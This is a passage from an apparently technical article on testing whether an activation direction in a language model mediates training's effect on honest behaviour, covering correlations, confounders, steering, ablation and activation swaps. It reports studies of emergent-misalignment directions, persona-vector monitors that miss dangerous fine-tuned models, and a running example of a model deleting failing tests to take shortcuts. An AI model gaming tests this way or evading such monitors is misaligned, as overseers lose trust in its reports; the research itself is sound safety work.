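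Comparing each scenario with itself before and after training removes baseline differences between kinds of scenario, such as those about deadlines and those about sales figures, but training can still affect each kind by a different amount. If it raises calm and honesty a lot in deadline scenarios and little in sales scenarios, the two changes will correlate across the whole set even when they are unrelated within each kind. The developer should therefore also compute the correlation after subtracting each kind's average activation shift and average behaviour change.

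### Realized and paper losses

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) examines one direction for several of these results and finds that some hold without the others. It starts from the realization effect, a finding in behavioural economics. A gambler who is losing but still at the table has a "paper" loss and tends to take more risk, hoping to break even. Once the gambler settles up, the loss is "realized" and the gambler tends to take less risk.

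Walsh and Barkett described such situations to 25 language models, which answered with a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. The models responded to the framing but didn't reproduce the human pattern. For instance, they wagered more in situations with large realized losses than in those with small ones.

They then examined the activations of one of the models, Google's Gemma 3 4B. Using 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was realized or on paper, they computed the difference between the two kinds of prompt in average activation at layer 18. The direction of this difference distinguished the two kinds well. On 756 new pairs, the realized prompt had the higher projection onto it in 91.1% of cases. On the 324 pairs that asked for a wager or an investment choice, the figure was 80.6%.

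The link to behaviour depended on the level of analysis:

| Comparison | Wager | Risk preference |
|---|---|---|
| Across prompts, per standard deviation of projection | +84.44 francs | +0.136 |
| The same, with controls | +5.21 francs | +0.134 |
| Within matched pairs, correlation of the two differences | 0.072 | 0.001 |

The association with wagers fell from 84 francs to 5 after controlling for the framing, the subject of the scenario, whether the outcome was good or bad, the size of the sums involved and which model had written the prompt. The reported p-value of 0.776 implies a 95% interval of about −31 to 41 francs for the remaining association, which excludes the original 84. Something about the prompts, such as larger sums, probably raised both the projection and the wager.

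The association with risk preference did not shrink in the same way. Its p-value rose only from 0.021 to 0.053 when the controls were added, so they don't account for it, although Walsh and Barkett note that the regression explains little of the variance. But the association vanished within matched pairs. Pairs in which realization moved the projection furthest were no more likely than others to show a change in risk preference.

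If all 324 pairs entered the calculation and were independent, the 95% interval for the wager correlation is about −0.04 to 0.18. Walsh and Barkett don't report how much a wager would vary if Gemma answered the same prompt again. If the projection shift and the wager change each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation as high as 0.36 would be compatible with that interval. The projection moved opposite to the average direction in about a fifth of pairs, so a lack of variation in the shifts can't explain the null result.

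Gemma's own wagers may also have differed little between the realized and paper versions of a situation, leaving little to mediate. The behavioural results pool 25 models, so they don't establish the size of this difference for Gemma.

Steering didn't reveal a hidden effect. Walsh and Barkett added the direction at four strengths and subtracted it at one. The average wager rose slightly every time, by 7 to 15 francs when they added the direction and by 12 when they subtracted it, and the median change was always zero. If the direction controlled wagers, adding and subtracting it should have moved them in opposite ways. Average risk preference shifted almost in order of strength, from +0.09 when they subtracted the direction to −0.08 at the strongest addition, but these changes are tiny on a five-point scale and the paper gives no intervals for them. Steering also disturbed the format of the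 answers, so about a quarter of the 648 prompts dropped out of each comparison.

As a check, Gemma also labelled each scenario as realized or paper. Adding the direction raised the share of "realized" labels from 14.0% to 19.8%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 12.0%. However, Gemma's accuracy was only 52% even without steering, and some prompts contained the instruction twice. So the direction may have a weak effect on how the model describes the situation, and no clear effect on what it stakes.

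These results cover one model with 4 billion parameters, one layer, and steering at the final token only. Another layer, or steering at every token, might work better. Walsh and Barkett also acknowledge that the direction may capture a broad contrast between open and closed situations instead of whatever variable is relevant to risk.

### Correlation across trained models

The most impressive correlations in this literature come from the persona-vector study, where each data point is a fine-tuned model. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on various datasets, some designed to bring out evil, sycophancy or invented facts and others containing flawed mathematics or bad medical advice. For each resulting model, they measured the average activation shift along a persona vector and how strongly the model showed the corresponding trait. The correlations between the two ranged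 from 0.76 to 0.97.

The difference between these figures and Walsh and Barkett's 0.072 doesn't show that persona vectors matter and the realization direction doesn't, because the studies compare different things and their data cover very different ranges. Suppose each unit of shift raises a behaviour score by 10 points, and everything else that affects the score has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 3 units, the correlation is 0.95. If they have a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 0.45, even though each unit of shift has the same effect. Datasets designed to produce both strongly evil models and ordinary ones will spread the shifts widely, which raises the correlation.

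A correlation across trained models also doesn't show how the changes are related across scenarios within each model. If three training runs raise calm by 1, 2 and 3 units on average and honesty by 10, 20 and 30 points, the correlation across runs is perfect, but within every run honesty could still have risen least in the scenarios where calm rose most.

The obvious confounder across scenarios is the amount of training, since more training tends to produce larger shifts along almost any direction. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) examines 24 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained to have a different trait, and measures the average change in activations on 50 neutral prompts. About half the length of each change lay along a single axis that all 24 shared, a general "fine-tuned" direction. Even models trained towards opposite traits moved in broadly similar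 directions. If a persona vector points partly along this axis, activations will shift along it in any model that has had enough training.

Chen and colleagues checked for this by correlating the shift along each persona vector with the strength of the other traits. Those correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.86, lower than the correlations between each vector's shift and its own trait, so the vectors do contain information about their own traits. But a vector for the wrong trait could reach 0.86, so a correlation of 0.8 across fine-tuned models is weak evidence for a particular direction.

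Nghiem and colleagues got similar results when they used the shift along a persona vector for "evil" to predict which of 468 saved model versions, from 36 training runs, had become broadly misaligned. The method missed only 3.7% of the dangerous versions but wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. Drift along the main axis of their seven traits was also an imperfect predictor. Two versions of Llama had moved equally far along it, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

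### A mediator without a correlation

Calm could mediate the entire effect of training on honesty and still not correlate with honesty across scenarios. The simplest case is the one where the regression slope couldn't be estimated because training shifted calm by the same amount in every scenario. Any differences between the measured shifts are then noise, so the correlation will be close to zero.

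The same thing can happen when the shifts vary but the scenarios differ in how much calm affects honesty. Suppose calm rises by 1, 2 and 4 units in three scenarios where each unit raises honesty by 20, 10 and 5 points respectively, so honesty rises by 20 points in each scenario. If the shifts were slightly larger in the least sensitive scenarios, the correlation would be strong and would depend on how quickly sensitivity fell, so its sign alone wouldn't show whether calm was the mediator.

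Saturation is a more specific version of the problem. For example, honesty might jump from 40% to 90% once calm passes 5 and then stay there. If every scenario starts at 4, a 2-unit rise in calm increases honesty as much as a 5-unit rise. The developer could check for this by plotting honesty against calm for both versions of the model, which would show a step or plateau even when the changes in calm and honesty look unrelated.

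Measurement noise also moves the correlation towards zero. A correlation near zero therefore counts against mediation only when the shifts vary across scenarios, a unit of calm has about the same effect on behaviour in each scenario, and repeated runs give similar values for both the shift and the behaviour change.

### A correlation without a mediator

The opposite error is probably more common, because many things can make two changes correlate. Scenario pressure, as in the earlier example, can raise calm and honesty through separate mechanisms. Some scenarios may also be easier to shift than others, whatever the treatment. If the model gives similar probabilities to different answers in a scenario, almost any training might change both its activations and its answer.

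Nadaf found something like this when he tried to forecast the effect of training on insecure code. For 75 clusters of prompts, he calculated how strongly the first training step would push the model towards misaligned answers, and compared this with how far its preferences moved during training. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.80, which is high for a forecast from a single step. But the first-step readings for insecure code correlated at 0.99 with those for the same code presented as teaching material, so the forecast mostly captured which prompts move easily. Nadaf's predictor was a gradient rather than an activation shift, but the same effect could inflate the developer's correlation.

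She could test for this by training a third version of the model for equally long on ordinary conversations. For each scenario, she would subtract the ordinary version's shift in calm from the patient version's, and do the same for honesty. If the correlation disappears, it came from scenarios where any training shifts both calm and honesty. If it remains, it is specific to training on patient conversations, though pressure or a neighbouring direction could still cause it.

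### How many scenarios, and how independent?

A correlation from a small set of scenarios is very imprecise. The usual interval comes from a transformation that Ronald Fisher introduced, which makes the sampling distribution of a correlation r roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For an observed correlation of 0.5 over 20 scenarios, z is 0.549 and the standard error is 0.243. The 95% interval for z is 0.07 to 1.02, which converts back to a correlation between about 0.07 and 0.77. That range runs from a negligible relation to a very strong one. With 200 scenarios, the interval for the same observed correlation is 0.39 to 0.60. The developer needs about 85 scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

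These numbers assume that the scenarios are independent, and test sets often aren't. It is tempting to write 20 templates and fill each one in ten ways, changing the names, the sums and the industry. Variants of one template will tend to have similar shifts and similar behaviour changes. When the true correlation is zero, the effective number of scenarios is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρₓ × ρᵧ)

where m is the number of variants per template, and ρₓ and ρᵧ are the correlations between variants of the same template in activation shift and in behaviour change. If both are 0.7, the developer's 200 scenarios are worth

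200 / (1 + 9 × 0.49) ≈ 37

To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation would have to reach 0.14 with 200 independent scenarios and 0.32 with 37. Resampling whole templates in the bootstrap gives an interval that accounts for the dependence between scenarios from the same template, just as the developer resamples whole scenarios when she has many runs of each.

Repeated observations from the same source don't always undermine a result. The 2,750 openings in the Assistant Axis experiment came from 275 roles. If each role counted as one observation, a correlation of 0.39 would still have an interval of about 0.29 to 0.49. In comparisons across trained models, each training run counts as one observation, so Nghiem and colleagues resampled their 36 runs rather than the 468 saved versions. This gave an interval of 11.8% to 42.0% for their false-alarm rate of 25.5%.

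### Searching many directions

Picking the best of many directions is riskier when there are few scenarios. The strongest chance correlation among 171 unrelated directions would typically be about 0.2 over 200 scenarios but about 0.6 over 20, which is larger than the 0.5 above.

Directions overlap and so do layers, so it is hard to count the independent attempts. A permutation test doesn't require that count. The developer shuffles the honesty changes among scenarios, recalculates the correlation for every direction and layer, and records the strongest. After a thousand shuffles, she knows how strong the best correlation tends to be when there is no relation. If her scenarios are variants of templates, she should shuffle whole templates, because shuffling individual scenarios would treat the variants as independent.

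When there are only a few planned tests, Holm's correction is simpler. It multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next smallest by m − 1 and so on, and raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. This can change a conclusion. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards and away from social events. At one of the weaker steering strengths, the 95% intervals for both effects excluded zero, but the adjusted p-values were 0.0549, so neither effect met the study's standard.

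A permutation test shows that some relation exists but not that it is specific to calm. Suppose training pushes activations mainly one way, and pushes them further in some scenarios than in others. The shift along almost any direction will then grow with the size of the push. If honesty also grows with the size of the push, the shift along almost any direction will correlate with honesty. The developer should therefore also compute the correlation for several hundred random directions and see where calm's correlation ranks among them by absolute value.

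A single random direction isn't enough as a control. The random direction in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* lowered the share of social events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the stronger settings, when a neutral control should have changed nothing. Nghiem and colleagues averaged over ten random sets of seven directions. A monitor built on random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous models, one built on unrelated concepts such as humour and formality missed 36.9%, and one built on their seven alignment traits missed 1.8%. Unrelated concepts are the tougher comparison because the researchers found them in a similar way to the traits.

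Even after these checks, the final estimate should come from held-out scenarios. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose the direction that steered best on one set of held-out texts and then measured its advantage on a second set. The developer can do the same for calm, but the second set must use new templates, because reusing the old ones would produce the same scenarios with different names.

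### What the correlation is good for

Correlations are easy to measure, so they are a sensible way to choose which directions to test by experiment. The best support for this use comes from Sofroniew and colleagues, who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity a preference score. The reading for "blissful" correlated with these scores at 0.71 and the reading for "hostile" at −0.74. By chance, the strongest correlation among 171 unrelated directions would be only about 0.35. They then steered with 35 of the vectors and found that a vector's correlation with preference closely matched its effect on preference when used for steering, with a correlation of 0.85 across the 35. Although they had selected vectors with both positive and negative correlations, which widens the range, and many emotion vectors overlap, the first experiment would still have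 been a good guide to which vectors to test.

The ranking is rougher in other studies. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tests directions linked to whether models give in and change their answers. One direction had a probe score of 0.632, which was significant in a test that shuffled labels within each question, so differences between questions don't explain it. Removing that direction changed nothing, and neither did removing a second with a score of 0.710. Removing a third, with a score of 0.778, reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions are too few to establish a threshold, but the first shows that a direction can have a real, statistically significant relation to behaviour within questions without affecting that behaviour. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the direction that best separated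 the activations steered the model only weakly and caused refusals and repetition.

The best direction for reading a concept can include parts that have no effect on it. Suppose one activation entry contains calm plus the effect of prompt length, and another contains prompt length alone. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives a cleaner reading of calm, so the direction with the highest correlation will include the second entry, even though changing that entry has no effect on calm. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions, from one that corrects for such background variation to the plain difference of averages. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, for truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for reading was. A developer who searches for the strongest correlation may therefore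 miss a better candidate for intervention.

The emotion rankings may not transfer between models either. According to *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Anthropic's later analysis found that emotion readings on preferred tasks correlated with the emotion's intensity (0.35 to 0.43 across models) but only inconsistently with its pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22).

The developer can also use the correlation for prediction, even if calm doesn't cause the behaviour. If calm readings reliably pick out the scenarios in which a new version will behave well, she can use them to decide where to test more carefully. But she can trust the prediction only in conditions like those in which she tested it. Nghiem and colleagues trained their monitor on models fine-tuned through small add-on matrices. When they applied it to versions of the same models in which training had changed all the weights,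 the share of dangerous versions it missed rose from 1.8% to about 21.5%. On a larger Qwen model that it hadn't been fitted to, it missed every dangerous version, and refitting it on data from that model reduced the share missed to 16.4%. The monitor also rarely gave early warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it flagged four before the model's behaviour crossed the danger threshold, 16 at the saved version where it crossed, and four afterwards.

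Testing for a correlation can also produce evidence against the mediation hypothesis. Before running new scenarios, the developer can write down the prediction that honesty will rise most in the 50 with the largest rise in calm, then check whether it does. Walsh and Barkett's realization direction had passed every readout test before it failed to predict wagers within pairs. Without that comparison, the 84 francs would have looked like support.

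## How does intervening on the direction test mediation?

A correlation gives the developer a candidate. To find out whether calm does any work, she has to change it herself and see whether the shortcut rate follows. She can do this by editing activations while the model runs. Let s be the calm direction, scaled to length one, and let z = s · h be the projection of an activation h. In the run she edits, the projection starts at z_own. In the same scenario under the other condition, it is z_other. Researchers commonly use three edits:

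| Edit | Formula | Projection afterwards | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | h′ = h + αs | z_own + α | Can moving the direction move the behaviour? |
| Ablation | h′ = h − z_own s | 0 | Does the behaviour depend on the direction? |
| Coordinate swap | h′ = h + (z_other − z_own)s | z_other | How much of the treatment's effect passes through the direction? |

Steering, ablation and the swap all move the activation along s and change nothing else, so they differ only in how far they move it. Suppose calm, measured along s, is 2.0 in the old model and 3.4 in the new one. Steering the old model with α = 10 raises its calm to 12, and ablation lowers it to 0. The swap sets it to 3.4, the level that training produced, so only the swap estimates how much of training's effect passes through calm.

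### From correlation to steering

In the preference experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, readings for "blissful" and "hostile" correlated with Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences at 0.71 and −0.74. The preferences came from 4,032 questions covering every pair of the 64 activities in both orders. The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

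They then split the activities into two halves, added an emotion vector at the tokens describing one half, and asked all the questions again. They left the other half unsteered. The vector was half the length of an average activation at each of the middle layers where they applied it. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity wins about 77% of comparisons when it is 212 points above its rival and about 15% when it is 303 points below.

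Descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant activities differ in many respects besides their "blissful" reading, and the correlations left open the possibility that any of those differences could have produced the preference. These shifts rule that out, because the steering experiment compares each activity's score with its own earlier score and leaves the wording unchanged.

Steering doesn't establish why the model prefers one activity to another without steering. Being trusted outscores formatting tables by 1,091 points. Steering shows that more bliss would make formatting tables more attractive, but not how many of those points come from the difference in bliss between the two descriptions. If steering by 10 units added 200 points and the descriptions differed by half a unit, bliss would account for about 10 of the 1,091 points. A swap would test this directly by giving the table description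 the bliss reading of the other description. The correlation of 0.85, across 35 vectors, between a vector's link with preference and its steering effect doesn't establish the cause either. Emotion vectors are arranged largely by how pleasant the emotion is, so a single pleasant–unpleasant axis could produce most of that correlation.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on such experiments, describes the extreme case, in which a vector has the same value for every real input. Steering along that vector can push activations outside the range that real inputs produce, and it might control behaviour very well. But swapping the vector's value between two inputs would change nothing, because the two values are equal. A treatment that works through the input therefore could not have affected behaviour through this vector.

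Steering should at least have opposite effects in opposite directions, a check that Walsh and Barkett's realization direction failed.

### Ablating a misalignment direction

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice. At each layer, they subtracted the model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers to get a direction. Adding the direction to the ordinary chat model at a single middle layer made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. Removing the directions from a trained model reduced misaligned answers from 11.25% to 0%, or to 1% when they used one direction instead of a separate one per layer.

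Removing the direction also lowered the rate of misaligned answers, from 20.2% to 4.5%, in a version of the model trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports. The direction came from neither this version nor its dataset, so the result is good evidence that the misbehaviour of both models depends on something they share.

Soligo and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction strongly mediates misaligned behaviour. It doesn't show that the direction mediates the effect of training, because ablation sets the projection to zero rather than to its value before training. In the developer's example, ablating calm in the new model would remove both the 1.4 units that training added and the 2.0 units already there. Ablation could therefore make a direction look essential even if training never changed it. In Goel and colleagues' Llama model, removing the refusal direction had a large effect,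 but undoing the protocol's shift had none.

Another of Soligo and colleagues' experiments comes closer to the training's own path. They trained a model through one very small add-on, which can only add multiples of a single vector, B, to the residual stream. B had a cosine similarity of just 0.04 with the misalignment direction. They then removed the misalignment direction in different places:

| Where they removed the direction | Fall in misalignment |
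|---|---|
| From B only, at layer 24 | 30% |
| From the whole residual stream, at layer 24 | 76% |
| From the whole residual stream, at every layer | 98% |

The edit to B removes only what training adds along the direction at that layer, while the edits to the stream also remove whatever the rest of the model adds there. So the behaviour depends heavily on the direction, but training only partly writes to it directly. Soligo and colleagues think later layers may convert other parts of B to the same effect. In support, they found that steering with B and steering with the misalignment direction changed downstream activations in partly similar ways, with a cosine similarity of 0.42.

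For all these percentages, an answer counted as misaligned only if a judge also rated it reasonably coherent, so an edit that merely made the model's answers incoherent would lower the percentages too. A study that reports an ablation should also report coherence.

### Swapping the coordinate

A swap takes three runs per scenario. The developer runs the scenario once under each condition and saves the projections, then reruns one condition with the other's projection in place of its own. Researchers often swap the whole activation instead, a method called activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of running a model on "The Colosseum is in" with an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" to see whether it answers "Paris". A coordinate swap changes only the activation's projection onto the direction, which is a single number.

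The usual summary is the share of the behavioural gap that the swap closes. With y for the rate of honest runs, there are two versions:

share when giving = (y(old with new calm) − y(old)) / (y(new) − y(old))

share when taking away = (y(new) − y(new with old calm)) / (y(new) − y(old))

In the four-cell table of invented rates, where the gap was 25 points, these are the same 40% and 28% as before. They are the natural indirect effects δ(0) and δ(1), divided by the total effect. The swap produces both mixed cells within the same scenario, so scenario difficulty can no longer be mistaken for an effect of calm.

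The developer should run swaps both ways because either one alone can mislead. Suppose training raised both calm and caution, and either is enough to prevent shortcuts. Giving calm to the old model would then close the entire gap, while taking it from the new model would close none of it, since caution would still prevent shortcuts. If shortcuts stop only when both are high, the first swap would close none of the gap and the second would close all of it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that such interactions enter any estimate of this kind.

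Testing both removal and addition also exposes damage from the edit itself. If the edit impairs the model and lowers its honesty by 10 points either way, removing calm appears to close 40% of the gap, but adding calm widens it by 40%, a share of −40%. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that shares can fall outside 0–100%. It also warns that a successful patch doesn't prove that the patched quantity is the only cause, and that a failed one doesn't prove it irrelevant.

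### A worked case: rumours and definite claims

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, applied the swap to a treatment that is easy to control. A prompt makes a false claim, for example that grass is purple, then asks what colour the grass is. The claim is worded with either high authority (the grass "is definitely purple") or low authority (there is "an unverified rumor" that it is purple). The model chooses among twelve colours, and the outcome is how often it chooses the claimed one. Qwen2.5-7B did so 90% of the time with high authority and 14% with low.

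The researchers built the authority direction from other prompts, in which the claim was true. They took the difference between the average activations at the two levels of authority, measured at the last token of the prompt. Since the correct answer is the same at both levels, this difference shouldn't simply encode a choice between the prompt and the model's memory.

Adding four times the average high–low difference along this direction at a single layer raised agreement with the claim from 14% to 76% on low-authority prompts. Subtracting three times the difference lowered agreement from 90% to 6% on high-authority prompts. These edits move the activation three or four times as far as a change of wording does on average, so the researchers also swapped the natural values between 400 matched pairs. They replaced the projection at eight layers (every second one from 10 to 24 in Qwen and Llama),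 took the donor values from unedited runs, and let the model recompute everything downstream after each edit. Swapping at only one layer had a smaller effect, presumably because later layers can restore the old value from the original wording.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closure as reported | 68% (61 to 75) | 56% (48 to 64) | 30% (25 to 37) |
| Average share per swap | 34% | 28% | 15% |

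To calculate the figures in the top row, Shih and colleagues add the effects of the two swaps and divide the sum by the gap only once, so a direction that carried the whole effect both ways would score 200%. The paper's abstract is therefore misleading when it describes these figures as the proportion of the authority effect that the swaps reproduce. The paper also defines a mediation index, which is half the gap closure and corresponds to the shares above. By that measure, the authority direction carries about a third of the effect in Qwen and about a seventh in OLMo. In Qwen, that is roughly 26 points of a 76-point gap, far less than the steering results might suggest.

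Random directions closed almost none of the gap in any model, but this is an easy test to pass because two matched prompts have nearly the same projection on a random direction. The difference z_other − z_own is therefore close to zero, and the swap hardly changes the activation. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of agents that ask users too many questions, acknowledges this limitation in its own random control. The control can rule out a fault in the editing procedure, but it can't rule out that any change to the activation of the same size would have narrowed the gap.

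Shih and colleagues therefore added control directions along which real activations vary. One kind was the difference between two activations from ordinary prompts, with any authority component removed. In Qwen, the strongest of these had an average share of 4.9%, against 35% for the authority direction. The authority direction was 2.9 times as effective as the strongest of these in Llama and 2.2 times in OLMo. A tougher kind was a random combination of the main patterns of variation, weighted by their size. The authority direction was 7 times as effective as the strongest of these in Qwen, but only 1.2 times in Llama and marginally more effective in OLMo. The claim that matched controls reproduce almost none of the effect fits Qwen but is hard to defend for Llama and OLMo.

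In Qwen, one coordinate carried 33% of the effect on 24 subjects that had played no part in choosing the directions. Adding a second raised this to 69%, and four carried 84%. The extra coordinates affect which source the model follows, but there is no evidence that they are specific to authority. When the researchers shuffled the authority labels and built new sets of directions in the same way, the shuffled pairs did at least as well as the real pair in all 99 attempts, and the shuffled sets of four did at least as well as the real set in 66 of 99.

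The direction was also less general than its name suggests. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction built from the colour questions closed 8.5% of the gap, compared with 57.4% for one built from the material questions (both on the doubled scale). In a further test on facts about states and countries, a direction built from other questions distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly. Swapping along it at any single layer moved the outcome by at most 0.038, whereas changing the authority itself moved it by 0.45 to 0.49. This is another direction that distinguishes the conditions but has little effect on the outcome, although swapping at several layers might have had more.

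Shih and colleagues got similar results on the material questions when they replaced individual donor values with the average for high or low authority. This is consistent with a claim about the typical effect of authority. It also means that the swap's success depends little on how authority readings vary among prompts with the same authority level.

A small share may mean that the direction carries little of the effect, or that no edit at that layer and token could carry much. Swapping the whole activation distinguishes these cases by providing a ceiling for comparison. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, used such a ceiling when they studied how a change of instruction alters a model's activations for the same texts or images. They replaced the activation under one prompt with a prediction of the activation under the other. Predictions that added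 the same shift to every item brought the model's behaviour closer to what the second prompt produces. Predictions that also mixed the dimensions with one another brought the behaviour closer still, and only these came close to reproducing how the second prompt arranges the items. When a prompt works in this way, a swap along one direction will miss part of its effect.

### Swapping between the original and the trained model

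The developer's treatment is training, so her donor and recipient are different models. The method changes little as long as both models have read the same tokens. She runs the old and new models on the same prompt, saves the calm projection at the last prompt token in each, and swaps the two values. She has to assume that the direction means the same thing in both models.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) shows why a researcher should test her chosen coordinate rather than assume it mediates the change in behaviour. Fine-tuning had raised a model's accuracy, and the researchers suspected that the gain came from a set of coordinates in what they call the Fourier plane. Copying the fine-tuned model's values for these coordinates into the original model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. They then found the directions along which the two models' activations differed most.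 Copying the values along 16 of these recovered about 91 to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance, a figure that includes the performance the original model already had. A few dimensions therefore carried most of the improvement, but they were not the Fourier-plane coordinates, which had the more appealing interpretation.

The effect of a swap also depends on which token positions are swapped. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Post-training made the answers less accurate on average. In two models with saved versions from each training stage, Laubrock exchanged whole internal states between versions. From the middle layers on, the states at positions after the text, rather than those of the text itself, carried the change in the answers. The developer could easily find a large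 calm shift on the words of a scenario, swap it at a middle layer and see no effect, because the part that affects the reply is at the tokens between the scenario and the reply.

Laubrock's models gave one-word answers, but the developer's models write long replies that soon diverge. By the fortieth token, the old model may be deleting a failing test while the new one explains why the test fails. Copying the value along the calm direction from one model to the other at that token would mix the effect of training with the effect of the different text.

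Teacher forcing is one way to avoid this problem. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) gives the original and the tuned model the same pair of replies, one that people preferred and one they rejected. It then replaces one layer's activations in one model with the other model's and measures the change in the log-probability margin between the two replies. Every token has an exact counterpart in the other model. However, this margin, like Nadaf's, doesn't directly measure behaviour.

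In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had one model generate text while it read from the other model's KV cache, which stores the information about earlier tokens that a transformer uses to produce the next one. They did this in both directions for 12 trained behaviours in three models. In one version, they swapped only the prompt's cache. In another, both models processed each new token of a single shared reply, so both always had the same text.

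Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 0.0% of the time before training on bad medical advice and 7.2% afterwards. When the original model used the trained model's cache throughout, it gave them 4.8% of the time, which is two-thirds of the gap. When the trained model used the original model's cache, most of its misalignment vanished. Habits such as always answering in German behaved similarly. Skills such as converting English sentences into a structured form mostly didn't transfer, which suggests that they depend on the new weights while the model generates its answer. For tendencies such as misalignment, the last token of the prompt had an especially large influence, so the developer could sensibly try her swap there first. But the trained models seemed to rely less on their caches when learning rates were higher or when training changed all the weights.

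The developer could adapt this shared-text method to a single coordinate. At each new token, she would run both models on the text so far and replace the old model's calm projection with the new model's. This shows how the old model behaves when its calm projection matches the new model's on the same text. Like other measurements on shared text, it may understate the full effect.

Some behaviours are spread over a whole reply and can't be identified from any single token. *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) studies these using contrasting long replies, such as one in verse and one in prose. It estimates how strongly each component of the model mediates the contrast, then steers only the strongest. When steering a small number of attention heads, this worked better than choosing heads by how well a probe could read the concept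 from them. The result is some of the more practical evidence that ranking components by intervention provides information missing from a correlational ranking.

### Which controls does the effect survive?

Any edit disturbs a model, so a change in behaviour after an edit isn't by itself evidence about calm. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how much controls can matter in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. They wanted to shift how readily models act, for example by calling a software tool. To do this, they derived a direction for willingness to act from each model's own Yes and No answers to questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. They then added this direction while the model worked through 600 other examples, half of which warranted a tool call.

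Eleven of the sixteen models moved significantly towards acting. Only four also met three further conditions:

- The shift was at least three times the largest shift from any of three other directions of the same length, two of them random and one perpendicular to the original.
- At least half of the shift remained after the researchers removed the parts of the direction that overlap with refusal, sycophancy and general engagement.
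- A stronger push had a consistently larger effect.

The models that failed did so for different reasons. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the control directions changed behaviour as much as the real one. In Llama-3.3-70B, the real direction had 18.5 times the effect of the controls, and 63% of the shift remained after the removal, so the model must have failed because its response to intervention strength was uneven. A study that used only a significance test would have reported eleven successes.

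Even random directions of the same length were weak controls. In four models, Dong and colleagues found that a random direction changed the balance between Yes and No far less than the real direction did. They then enlarged two random directions per model, aiming to disturb the answers as much as the real direction had. Four of the eight did not change the model's willingness to act. The other four made the model give the same answer to every question before reaching that level of disturbance. Unlike the real direction, none made a model more willing to act while preserving its ability to tell good cases from bad.

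Dong and colleagues also scored the two kinds of example separately, and the developer should do the same. Steering raised the rate of tool calls in one Mistral model from 37% to 55%, but accuracy fell by 3 points because the model also called tools where it shouldn't have. Similarly, steering her model along the calm direction might make it report failure more often in every scenario, including those where the code works. To detect this, she needs some scenarios in which "the tests pass" is the honest answer.

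Other controls check what the direction represents. *Human Interventions as Labels* compares its direction for asking too many questions with a control direction built from blunt instructions to always ask or never ask. Unlike a random direction, this control represents a real contrast. The developer could use politeness or sentence length as her control, provided that training shifted it about as much as calm. If a swap along politeness closes as much of the gap as a swap along calm, she has no reason to single out calm.

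A direction's effect may also come from the wording of the prompts used to build it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) tests this by removing the component tied to that wording. For directions built from task instructions, the effect on risky behaviour fell to about an eighth of its original size and was no longer distinguishable from zero, but these directions kept about 60% of their effect on how the model described itself. Directions built from the model's own choices kept about 70% of their effect on behaviour.

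Multiple-choice tests need another control, because a direction derived from questions where "A" means acceptable may just favour the letter A. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reassigns the labels and checks whether steering follows the letter or its meaning. Yes/no questions have the same problem. When Dong and colleagues changed their question from whether an action would be wise to whether it would be unwise, so that "No" meant "act", the new direction was almost perpendicular to the original in three of the four models they report. They therefore judged steering by what the models did next and drew no conclusions from where the direction pointed.

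## When do interventions give the wrong answer about mediation?

Even when an edit along the calm direction changes behaviour more than an edit along any control direction, it can give the developer a wrong estimate of the share of the effect that calm mediates. One reason is that calm acts together with other factors.

### Mediators that depend on each other

Suppose training raised both calm and caution, and honesty rose from 60% to 85%. In the new model, the developer returns one or both of them to their old values:

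| Edit to the new model | Honest runs if honesty needs both | Honest runs if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Old calm | 60% | 85% |
| Old caution | 60% | 85% |
| Old calm and old caution | 60% | 60% |

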